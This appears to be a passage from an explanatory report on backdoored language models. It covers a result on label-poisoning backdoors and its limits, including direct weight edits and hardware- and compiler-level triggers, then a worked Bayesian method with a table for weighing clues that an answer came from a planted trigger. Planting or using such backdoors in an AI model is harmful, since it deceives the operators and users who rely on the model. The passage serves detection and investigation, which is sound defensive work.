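Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that an attacker who plants a secret rule only through the labels of training examples can't plant one that is too hard for a defender to learn. If training can teach the model the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

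Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The defender still needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and these may be available only after an incident. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training. It therefore gives no guarantee against the hardware-triggered and compiler-triggered backdoors, which involve direct changes to weights.

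### Weighing the evidence

Since no single test can settle the question of intent, an investigator has to combine clues. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the clue if planted / probability of the clue if innocent).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 strange answers comes from a planted trigger, so the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. An investigator then learns that the errors always favour the same supplier, and judges this to be 90 times more likely if someone planted a trigger than if no one did. The odds rise to 90 to 9,999, a probability of only about 0.9%.

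The investigator next finds that the weights on the server differ from the publisher's file, and that nobody recorded a change. If this is 100 times more likely with a planted trigger than without one, and independent of the first clue, the odds of a planted trigger rise to 0.9 to 1. That is a probability of about 47%, so an innocent explanation is still slightly more likely.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody has measured for planted triggers.

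| Share of strange answers that someone planted | After the first clue | After both clues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 99% |

Some impressive-looking clues hardly change the odds. An error that repeats every time on every GPU of the same type can't be a random fault, but it could still come from either a software bug or a planted trigger. The investigator also has to check that the clues are independent. For example, a careless update that installed the wrong version of the AI model could explain both the changed file and the errors that favour one supplier, so the second clue should raise the odds by much less than a factor of 100.
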